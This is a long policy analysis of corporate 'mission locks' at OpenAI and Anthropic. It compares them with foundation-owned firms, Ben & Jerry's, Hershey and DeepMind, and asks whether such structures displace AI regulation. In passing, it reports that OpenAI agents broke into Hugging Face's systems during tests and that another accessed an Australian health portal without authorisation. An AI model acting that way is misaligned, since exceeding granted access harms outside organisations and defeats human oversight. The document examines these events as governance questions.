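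The complaint appears to quote one of the Foundation's directors. To show how urgent the danger is, it cites "current and former employees" who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The quoted sentence matches one in the statement that Christiano, a former employee, published when he joined the board.

#### Whether meetings and information rights helped

OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble in May 2026, so Bonta's office could have held at least one of its quarterly meetings with senior PBC managers before OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Neither side has published the dates or contents of their meetings. OpenAI may have said nothing about the warnings, or Bonta's staff may not have recognised their importance.

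Bonta's later actions suggest that his rights to meetings and information gave him too little. He used subpoenas, and he complains that even these produced mostly public material. The subpoenas alone do not prove that the meetings failed, because prosecutors often subpoena cooperating companies to get evidence that will stand up in court. But if regular meetings had kept his office well informed, it would have had less reason to complain that OpenAI was withholding a full list of incidents. The known admission of more than 80 incidents came to light through his investigation.

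As of 3 September 2026, OpenAI had not published the first of its promised annual reports on the mission, which was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain how the committee had learned of the safety incidents and what it had done about them. The coalition also asked whether the Foundation would keep its powers after a public sale of shares, for which OpenAI had filed confidentially in June. A report that answered those questions would be more useful than another general statement of OpenAI's aims, but the agreement lets the company decide what counts as progress.

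### Delaware's inquiry

Delaware moved more slowly. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that the state's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face incident. Jennings had approved the restructuring only a year earlier. Her office can also enforce the Foundation directors' duties under Delaware's charity law, so it could ask what the committee knew in May and June and whether its members did enough to find out.

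## How mission locks have fared in other companies

OpenAI's agreement with California is barely a year old, and Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Some other companies have had mission locks for much longer. For example, a foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s.

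### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business. The foundation has no owners, and its directors often choose their own successors, as OpenAI's do. Such foundations matter most in Denmark. Thomsen (2013), in *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy*, found that the companies they control account for 5 to 10 percent of the economy but most of the country's stock market value and research spending.

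*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned companies with Danish companies under other kinds of ownership. It found that the foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

Studies have found foundation-owned companies about as efficient as investor-owned ones, even though foundation directors gain nothing personally from higher profits. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, looks for the reason using data on more than a hundred Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. It finds that companies did better financially when the foundation's board kept its distance from the company's management. This is some evidence for separate boards,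 which OpenAI mostly lacks.

The 2018 study has two weaknesses. In a *Corrigendum*, Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, had helped pay for the research, though the grant agreement guaranteed scientific freedom. The bigger one is selection bias, because founders tend to leave a company to a foundation once it has succeeded, and a successful company might outlive its rivals under any owner.

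These studies also measure how long businesses last and how well they perform, not whether they protect the public. An AI company could borrow little, keep its managers for decades and still release dangerous models. Danish foundations seldom face a conflict between business success and the public interest. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the drug company Novo Nordisk a stable basis and to pay for medical research and other good causes, so it needs the company to make money.

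That foundation used its power in October 2025 in a commercial dispute. Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the market for obesity drugs, and the foundation wanted to replace directors faster than the board did. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over as chair of the company. The episode shows that a guardian with most of the votes can replace a board that disagrees with it, but not that a foundation would do so to prevent harm if that meant less profit.

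### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a guardian without money or managers

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a social mission that could conflict with profit. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of 11 directors. Nine were independent, chose their own successors and could lose their seats only if most of the nine agreed. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

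*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) traces what happened next through contracts and court filings. (Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.) For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. The board later said its objections had stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008.

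In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive, who answered to Unilever, also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, so the board's decision ended up making the sales it opposed harder to stop.

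They sued, and Unilever agreed that December to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would select with Unilever's consent. The two sides were back in court by 2024, partly over which groups would get the money. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, after a dispute over an audit.

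Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two other directors, and told the rest to sign its code of conduct. They resigned instead, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

Mission locks failed wherever the owner had kept control. At Ben & Jerry's, the chief executive appointed by Unilever could rewrite the board's announcement, Unilever could transfer the Israeli business before the directors got to court, and the next owner could change the rules on who was eligible to serve on the board. Anthropic's Trust is in a stronger position because it elects directors who can dismiss the chief executive. But it depends on the company for money. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic pays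 the Trust a modest amount to cover its expenses.

They also argue that the directors had gone beyond their mission. The merger agreement tied the board to the company's "historical social mission", which had mostly concerned farming, ingredients and charity. The company's articles described the mission as "nonpartisan", but they also mentioned eliminating injustices in "international communities", so the directors had a basis for their view. A mission of "benefiting humanity" leaves even more room for such disagreements.

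### Hershey and public intervention

A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey and uses the income to run a school for children from poor families. Fried and Reiter put the trust's voting power at roughly 80 percent. In July 2002 the trustees themselves announced that they were looking for a buyer for the company because they wanted to diversify the trust's investments.

Residents of the company's home town in Pennsylvania protested, along with workers and former pupils. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was then running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale because of the harm it would do to the town. The judge issued a temporary injunction in early September. Two weeks later the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. By the end of the year, most of the trustees had left, and the legislature had made it harder for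 a charitable trust to sell control of a Pennsylvania company.

The case is encouraging for anyone who relies on an attorney general to preserve a lock. Fisher got his injunction within weeks, and if OpenAI's Foundation decided to surrender its special shares, California would have 21 days to examine the plan before asking a judge to block it.

But the trust existed for the school's pupils, and it is doubtful that abandoning the sale helped them. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimated that it cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. Fisher answered to Pennsylvania's voters, many of whom cared more about local jobs. California's attorney general could face similar pressure from voters over local jobs.

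### DeepMind's attempt to add a lock after its sale

Google bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained promises of an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology, but Google owned the company. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected the idea and that DeepMind's managers had told staff the talks were over.

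DeepMind had little to bargain with. It was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year and relied on Google's parent company, Alphabet, to cover the losses. Its researchers could have threatened to leave, but they would have needed another source of computing power. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and in February 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

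Ben & Jerry's negotiated its independent board while it could still refuse the sale, and that board lasted more than 20 years despite its flaws. The comparison with DeepMind suggests that founders should secure a lock before they give up control. It cannot show whether an independent DeepMind would have been safer, since DeepMind would still have needed someone to pay for its research.

### Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians

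Fried and Reiter use the Ben & Jerry's dispute to criticise the locks at OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can sacrifice investors' profits for a social mission. They count only three companies that have combined such guardians with outside investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the organisations that control those companies need profits to carry out their missions.

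Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter warn that guardians may also do too much. A company can reward directors for raising profits, but it has no comparable way to reward them for benefiting society, and investors cannot replace guardians who use their power badly. Guardians may then hurt both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, when OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company, Altman kept his job, and several researchers known for their concern about safety eventually left.

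The evidence of harm to investors is weaker than this account suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the July 2021 announcement, but it also published disappointing results that month. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when many other things could have moved the price. OpenAI's investors were certainly at risk in November 2023, but those who kept their stakes have since seen the company's value rise more than tenfold.

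It is also unclear whether OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The later review traced the dismissal to a loss of trust in Altman, not to concerns about product safety. Fried and Reiter reply that the result was bad whatever the motive. That is a fair criticism of the directors' judgment, but two failures cannot show how often guardians overreach. Fried and Reiter's own history of Ben & Jerry's includes two decades without an open conflict. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has formally asked for two delays, apparently without causing a crisis.

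#### The investor "kill switch"

In May 2026 Fried and Reiter judged Anthropic's arrangement much less risky for investors than OpenAI's, mostly because a supermajority of shareholders could end the Trust, a power they called a "kill switch". They expected it to work mainly as a threat, making the trustees back away from anything that most investors strongly opposed. They thought investors would probably not use it in a real emergency, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. They accepted that the kill switch made the trustees more likely to do too little.

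Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's kill switch was untested, and Anthropic changed it before anyone could test it. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, founders and employees together have held the power to overrule the Trust since the listing. Fried and Reiter call guardians "fully insulated" if investors have no kill switch. By that definition, Anthropic now falls in the same category as OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, the one they consider most dangerous for investors.

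A second protection for investors has weakened. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter studied, certain board decisions could require either the votes of 61 percent of the directors or the consent of the director elected by preferred shareholders. The Trust's four directors make up 57 percent of a board of seven, too few to reach 61 percent on their own. loops found that by October 2026 the charter no longer contained this rule.

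The trustees have gained only part of the power that investors lost. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a new check on one of the Trust's four seats. If the trustees choose someone for that seat, or remove its holder without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. The trustees can therefore freely fill only three of the seven board seats, and their majority depends on the fourth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) accordingly describes the Trust as "generally" having the authority to elect and remove these directors.

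The main threat to the trustees now comes from founders and employees instead of outside investors. This makes a sudden loss for investors less likely than Fried and Reiter's category implies, because founders and employees own shares too.

Fried and Reiter also predicted that few companies would choose fully insulated guardians after what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati adopted no guardians at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. But within seven months of the paper, Anthropic had taken the kill switch away from investors, and investors still bought its shares. It may have reassured them that so much of the power would go to founders, a familiar kind of controlling shareholder.

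### Conditions that went with lasting locks

| Lock | Power over the company's board | Guardians' money | Separate boards | Outside enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish foundations | Usually a majority of votes | Dividends | Varies | State supervisor of foundations |
| Hershey Trust | Roughly 80 percent of votes | Dividends | Some overlap | Pennsylvania's attorney general |
| Ben & Jerry's board | Chose nine of 11 directors, but with limited powers | Came from the owner | No, the guardians were company directors | None |
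| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints all directors | Large shareholding | Mostly shared | Two attorneys general |
| Anthropic's Trust | Elects four of seven directors, one subject to a possible employee vote | Company covers expenses | Yes | None |

The evidence is strongest for voting control as a way to protect a company's mission. The Danish foundations and the Hershey Trust have it, while the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's never had power over the company's management, and DeepMind's founders could not regain voting control. But OpenAI's board was defeated in November 2023 even though it had full legal control.

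Independent money probably helps too. Unilever could cut off the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's funding, whereas a controlling foundation chooses the directors who decide what dividends it receives. The evidence for an outside enforcer comes mainly from Hershey, where the attorney general preserved the lock but arguably not its purpose. The evidence for separate boards comes largely from the Danish data, which cover financial performance. Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* generally favours foundation ownership but stresses that it needs exceptional leadership and robust governance, which no charter can guarantee.

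All this evidence is correlational, and the lasting locks have something else in common that could explain their success. Their guardians seldom have to choose between the mission and the company's profits. Bosch, the German engineering group, and Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, avoid much of the conflict by having no outside investors. Since 2022 a purpose trust, the same legal form as Anthropic's Trust, has held Patagonia's voting shares. Leading AI companies could hardly do without outside investors, because they need enormous sums to pay for computing power. None of the lasting locks has had to protect the public from a company's most profitable product while investors were paying to build it.

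## Whether private structures displace public rules

A mission lock that fails under pressure does more damage if lawmakers were relying on it. Calling these locks a "substitute" for public control can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Companies offer their structure as a reason not to regulate them. Letters, testimony or lobbying papers that make this argument would support the claim.
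- Lawmakers do less because the structure exists. The best evidence would be a legislator or governor who gave this reason, or a bill that went easier on companies with a lock.
- The structure fills a gap that lawmakers would have left anyway. In that case the lock would come before any serious bill, and the company would have no special reason to resist one later.

A private structure displaces public rules if lawmakers would have passed them in its absence; otherwise, it fills a gap. The two cases look alike because both have a private structure and no law.

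Companies can also offer other private arrangements, such as published safety policies, voluntary testing agreements and industry standards. They mention these to lawmakers much more often than they mention who elects their directors.

### Calls for licensing in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". In the same testimony he described OpenAI's nonprofit control and its cap on profits. Dario Amodei testified that July, introducing Anthropic as a public benefit corporation and asking for a regime of testing and audits. Neither argued that his company's structure made a law unnecessary. The structures may still have reassured some senators, but nothing in the record shows that they did.

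Congress never created the agency. After interviewing OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. OpenAI's nonprofit had the same legal control over the business in both years, so its mission lock cannot explain the change. A new administration in Washington is a likelier cause.

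### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued them over serious harm.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener. He wrote that it would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. His argument did not depend on the nonprofit's control of OpenAI.

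Anthropic first asked for amendments to the bill. After winning some, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. As an argument for the law, it pointed out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already voluntarily adopted safety policies like those the bill required, while some other developers had none or were vague about them.

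Google and Meta opposed the bill, but Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation three months earlier. OpenAI, which opposed the bill, had the strictest mission lock of the five companies at the time.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings, and he did not mention how AI companies govern themselves. The message may not include all his reasons, but it gives no evidence that mission locks made him less willing to act.

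### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it, arguing that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programmes. This argument suggests that Anthropic did not think its own mission lock was enough.

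Sources disagree about whether OpenAI supported SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls it a law that OpenAI "once fought". Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists it among the laws OpenAI "has supported". Timing explains some of the difference. In August 2025, before the bill passed, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The proposed substitute for state law was an agreement with another government, and the nonprofit had no part in it.

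New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025 Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, criticised an early version as too broad and warned of heavy fines for technical infractions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to SB 53 in December, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) endorsed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315.

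The two companies became more supportive as the bills required less of them. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which resembles what leading developers were already doing, and it dropped SB 1047's requirement for outside audits. Voluntary practice may therefore have displaced stricter rules by giving legislators an easy template. But Google and Meta had published safety frameworks too, so this effect would not depend on a mission lock.

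### Federal attempts to override state law

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from "overly burdensome state laws" and offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that the ban was "far too blunt an instrument" and called for a federal transparency standard. He warned that companies could have less reason to disclose risks voluntarily as their models became more powerful. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

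OpenAI now wants Congress to copy the state laws into a federal statute and then stop states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI calls this plan "reverse federalism", and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says it "preempts the states". A strong federal statute would move public control to Washington, while a weak one would take powers from the states without giving them to anyone else. OpenAI's mission lock would not replace the lost state rules in either case.

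### Political spending

In August 2025 a group of investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million that year. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, when he was running for Congress.

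The Brockmans gave their own money and did not need OpenAI's approval. But one of OpenAI's most senior officers was paying for a campaign against the author of a law that OpenAI welcomed. Even if OpenAI had made the donation, the mission-only rule might not have covered it.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta was putting about $65 million into groups that back industry-friendly candidates in state elections. Of the two companies with mission locks, Anthropic funded one side and OpenAI's president funded the other.

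### Companies with and without locks

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission lock | Nonprofit control | The Trust | None | None | None since May 2024 |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Founder in favour |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed the safety chapter only |
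| Testing by the US government before release | Agreed in 2024 | Agreed in 2024 | Agreed in 2026 | Had not agreed by July 2026 | Agreed in 2026 |

The testing agreements are the best evidence that mission-locked companies are more open to public oversight, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed them about two years before Google and xAI. The Next Web described Meta as the last major holdout in July 2026. But the agreements are voluntary, and companies can withdraw at any time. No statute requires testing before release, and the federal testing centre has no authority to block a model, according to an earlier article from The Next Web.

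On the European code, Google sided with the two companies that have locks, but those two split on SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth on safety while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although neither has a lock. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses, so the locks made no visible difference on that issue.

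Five companies are too few to establish a pattern. Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because the same people usually choose both the structure and the lobbying position. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they created the Trust, and they would probably have supported some regulation without it.

### OpenAI's request for stronger rules in California

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California on 21 August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. The law had not required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

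According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI wrote to Newsom in favour of shutdown controls and independent audits. The *Report Card* objects that the company's own reforms are still voluntary. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which contained versions of both measures.

On 9 September Lehane endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessments, AI auditors, young people's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic genes. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and said it had reconsidered because AI's capabilities had recently jumped. He also argued that publicly accountable standards should replace a "fragmented system of private governance". Six days later OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this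 was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside audits.

These statements count heavily against the idea that OpenAI uses its lock to fend off regulation. Lehane could have presented the Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee as an alternative to a law, but he mentioned neither. Still, OpenAI had good reason to look cooperative after a serious failure, and California opened an investigation of it that month. Endorsing a bill also takes much less commitment than spending money and political influence to pass it. Lehane wanted federal safety rules to cover only a "handful" of well-funded laboratories, which can afford to comply.

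Newsom's latest step came on 18 November, two days after California sued OpenAI. He released wide-ranging policy recommendations on AI's risks, including a "kill switch" to halt dangerous releases, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so acting on the recommendations will largely be up to his successor and the legislature.

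California also has to decide how to apply the existing law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One co-author is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former trustee who now works for Anthropic. His part in the report is a small example of how people from these private structures can help shape public rules instead of displacing them.

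### The proposed industry safety body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation to test the most powerful AI models before release. He based it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members but answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Altman and Amodei published their own plans within weeks. All three wanted independent testing before release and a single body to set standards, but The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that they disagreed about how much power Washington should have.

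The White House drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the draft had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had openly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which recounts later reporting by The Information.

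The three companies went ahead without government oversight. They tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors, support independent testing before release, and specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments. The planners had not decided who could join or whether the body would run tests itself. Meta and most developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. One possible scientific adviser was Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list.

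The comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement. Federal law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews its rules. An AI company could presumably refuse to join the new authority, or leave it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no account of what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

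Competitors have the opposite worry, that the authority will have too much power over them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel". The advocacy group ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that those who might gain from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them".

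The order of events suggests that the private body is filling a gap rather than displacing public rules. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight and turned to a private one when that plan stalled. Lehane also wrote that industry standards should "complement—not replace" mandatory rules. But the White House asked the companies to agree first, which gave it a reason to wait for them, and long talks could delay public rules. This is the closest the record comes to a government doing less because of a private arrangement. However, the arrangement is a standards body rather than a corporate structure, and one of its three sponsors, Google, has no mission lock.

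In late September the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. More voluntary promises have followed. On 29 September the White House announced an industry pledge that Zuckerberg had reportedly drafted and that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). In early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others accepted ten principles that a British foundation had drafted (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

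### How far the evidence reaches

In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers pointed Bonta to the nonprofit's continued control, which is the clearest case of a company using its mission lock to argue against public intervention. Bonta still obtained further terms from the company. OpenAI was also arguing with a law enforcer about its own structure, which is different from asking legislators to drop a safety law.

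Evidence that locks have made governments passive is also thin. By August 2026 three states had enacted laws on frontier safety, according to ARI (2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the report card. In Australia, a failure at a company with a mission lock led the government to regulate more. It announced mandatory duties for frontier developers in November, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects the legislation in early 2027, along with a dedicated regulator.

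Britain has been slower. In October, its AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would work with industry on best practice. A month later, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the missing legal powers in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including a power to stop dangerous development. Reliance on voluntary cooperation may partly explain these gaps, but companies can cooperate in this way without a mission lock.

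Mission locks may still have discouraged legislation without leaving a record. For example, a legislator who has confidence in Anthropic's Trust may never draft a bill. Comparing states or periods would not reveal this effect, because the same companies operate in every state and OpenAI had its lock years before any legislature considered a serious bill on frontier AI. Researchers could look for it by interviewing legislative staff, or by describing the same company to them with and without a lock and asking how strictly the law should treat it. For now, the evidence best supports the view that the locks fill gaps in public rules. Voluntary safety policies and industry standards are more likely than the locks to have displaced stricter laws.

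## The case for and against private trusteeship

Even if mission locks only fill gaps in public rules, the choice of who fills those gaps needs a justification. Founders defend private trusteeship mainly by arguing that it might prevent harm, while critics ask what entitles the trustees to decide.

### The founders' case

OpenAI and Anthropic have given similar reasons for binding themselves:

1. AI can do great harm to people who have no dealings with the company that builds it.
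2. Investors will press the company to move quickly despite that harm.
3. Governments are too slow or too poorly informed to prevent it.
4. Developers who care about safety should therefore bind themselves.

Anthropic's account of the Trust starts from externalities, the harms or benefits that a deal creates for people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can demand better terms if a company's conduct harms them, but the general public has no contract with the company and so can't bargain. Anthropic concluded that ordinary corporate governance serves the public worse as externalities grow, and it thought AI's could be larger than any before. Later events support this part of the argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests in which Hugging Face had no part.

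The claim about investors depends partly on who can vote directors out, and partly on competition. Not For Private Gain quotes a passage in OpenAI's Charter that warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Investors put pressure on OpenAI by making large sums conditional on its restructuring. But a lock that restrains only investors leaves founders and employees free to rush, and both may want to. Founders may believe that the world will be safer if they build advanced AI first, and employees own shares too.

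The claim about governments was stronger when Anthropic made it in 2023 than it is now that three states have frontier safety laws. It also implies that private trusteeship should be temporary. If trustees are needed because the law is behind, their role should shrink as the law catches up. But under the plan Anthropic announced, the Trust's power would grow as the company matured, with no provision for it to shrink if legislators acted.

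Even if all three premises are true, they show only that somebody should restrain AI companies, not that a company should choose who restrains it. The argument also assumes that safety-minded people should be building advanced AI at all. Anthropic answers that it needs advanced models to study, and that a successful company can start a "race to the top" on safety. But if each new laboratory mostly makes the others hurry, a mission lock restrains a danger that the company helped to create.

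The founders can fairly say that, as a handful of people starting a company in 2021, they could not pass a statute but could restrain themselves by writing a trust into their investment documents.

### The democratic objection

The case against private trusteeship also has premises that can be examined separately:

1. Decisions that put everyone at risk need the consent of the people affected, or at least accountability to them.
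2. Trustees chosen by a company's insiders, or by one another, supply neither.
3. Good intentions do not make up for this.

Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate in public policy at Harvard, raised a version of this objection against Anthropic in Compact magazine. He wrote that people normally expect private companies to act in their own interest, and that only states may claim to act for all their citizens. In his account, Anthropic belongs to a long tradition of technology companies and enthusiasts taking over the role of governments. In 1996 the internet activist John Perry Barlow declared that governments had no sovereignty online. In 2020 Meta set up an Oversight Board, a private "Supreme Court" for disputes about what users may post. McGlynn also draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in 1999 that software regulates people by determining what they can do with it. On this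 view, AI companies already govern, and setting up a trust to act for humanity makes their claim to govern explicit.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kind master. Applied to AI, his argument implies that a public protected by wise trustees still depends on their goodwill and has no remedy if they change their minds.

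Rob Reich makes a related criticism of large charitable foundations in *Just Giving* (2018). Businesses lose customers and politicians lose votes when they serve people badly, but foundations don't face either penalty. Reich still defends foundations when they use this freedom to run long-term experiments that companies and governments avoid, and leave the public to adopt or reject the results. Anthropic could claim this defence, since it called the Trust an experiment. But a foundation can stop funding a bad teaching method, while the release of a dangerous model may be impossible to undo.

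The objection's first premise is too broad. Central banks, vaccine makers and newspapers all make decisions that affect nearly everyone, and few people want to vote on each decision. A more defensible premise is that accountability should increase as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse, which would still cover the most advanced AI.

The democratic objection also applies more strongly to some of the trustees' decisions than to others. If trustees hold back a model, the public goes without a product that the company had no duty to sell. The lack of consent is more serious if the directors they chose approve a dangerous model, because people then bear a risk they never accepted. But the company would have imposed the same risk without trustees, so much of the objection is to private companies building dangerous AI, whoever controls them.

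#### Failed locks and working locks

Critics of mission locks often argue both that the locks do not work and that private trustees should not have such power even if they use it well. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen made the first argument when he called the Foundation's control of OpenAI "illusory".

If the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the warning signs in June 2026 and stopped the tests before the break-in at Hugging Face, that would have answered Weissman's objection. McGlynn could still have asked why the public's only protection from the agents was an unelected committee.

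Fixing a mission lock that gives way under pressure conflicts with making its trustees more accountable. Trustees who are harder to remove can better resist pressure, but they answer to fewer people. When Anthropic took away outside investors' power to end the Trust, it strengthened the lock against commercial pressure and left the trustees accountable to a smaller group. Critics who want trustees to be both stronger and more accountable have to say whom they should answer to instead.

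### Replies from law and from ordinary companies

Defenders reply that trusteeship and legislation are compatible. Dario Amodei took this position in 2026, when he said that Anthropic was not a democratically elected body and that "Congress needs to act", though it "doesn't move fast". When lobbying, companies have seldom cited their mission locks as an argument against laws, which gives this reply some support.

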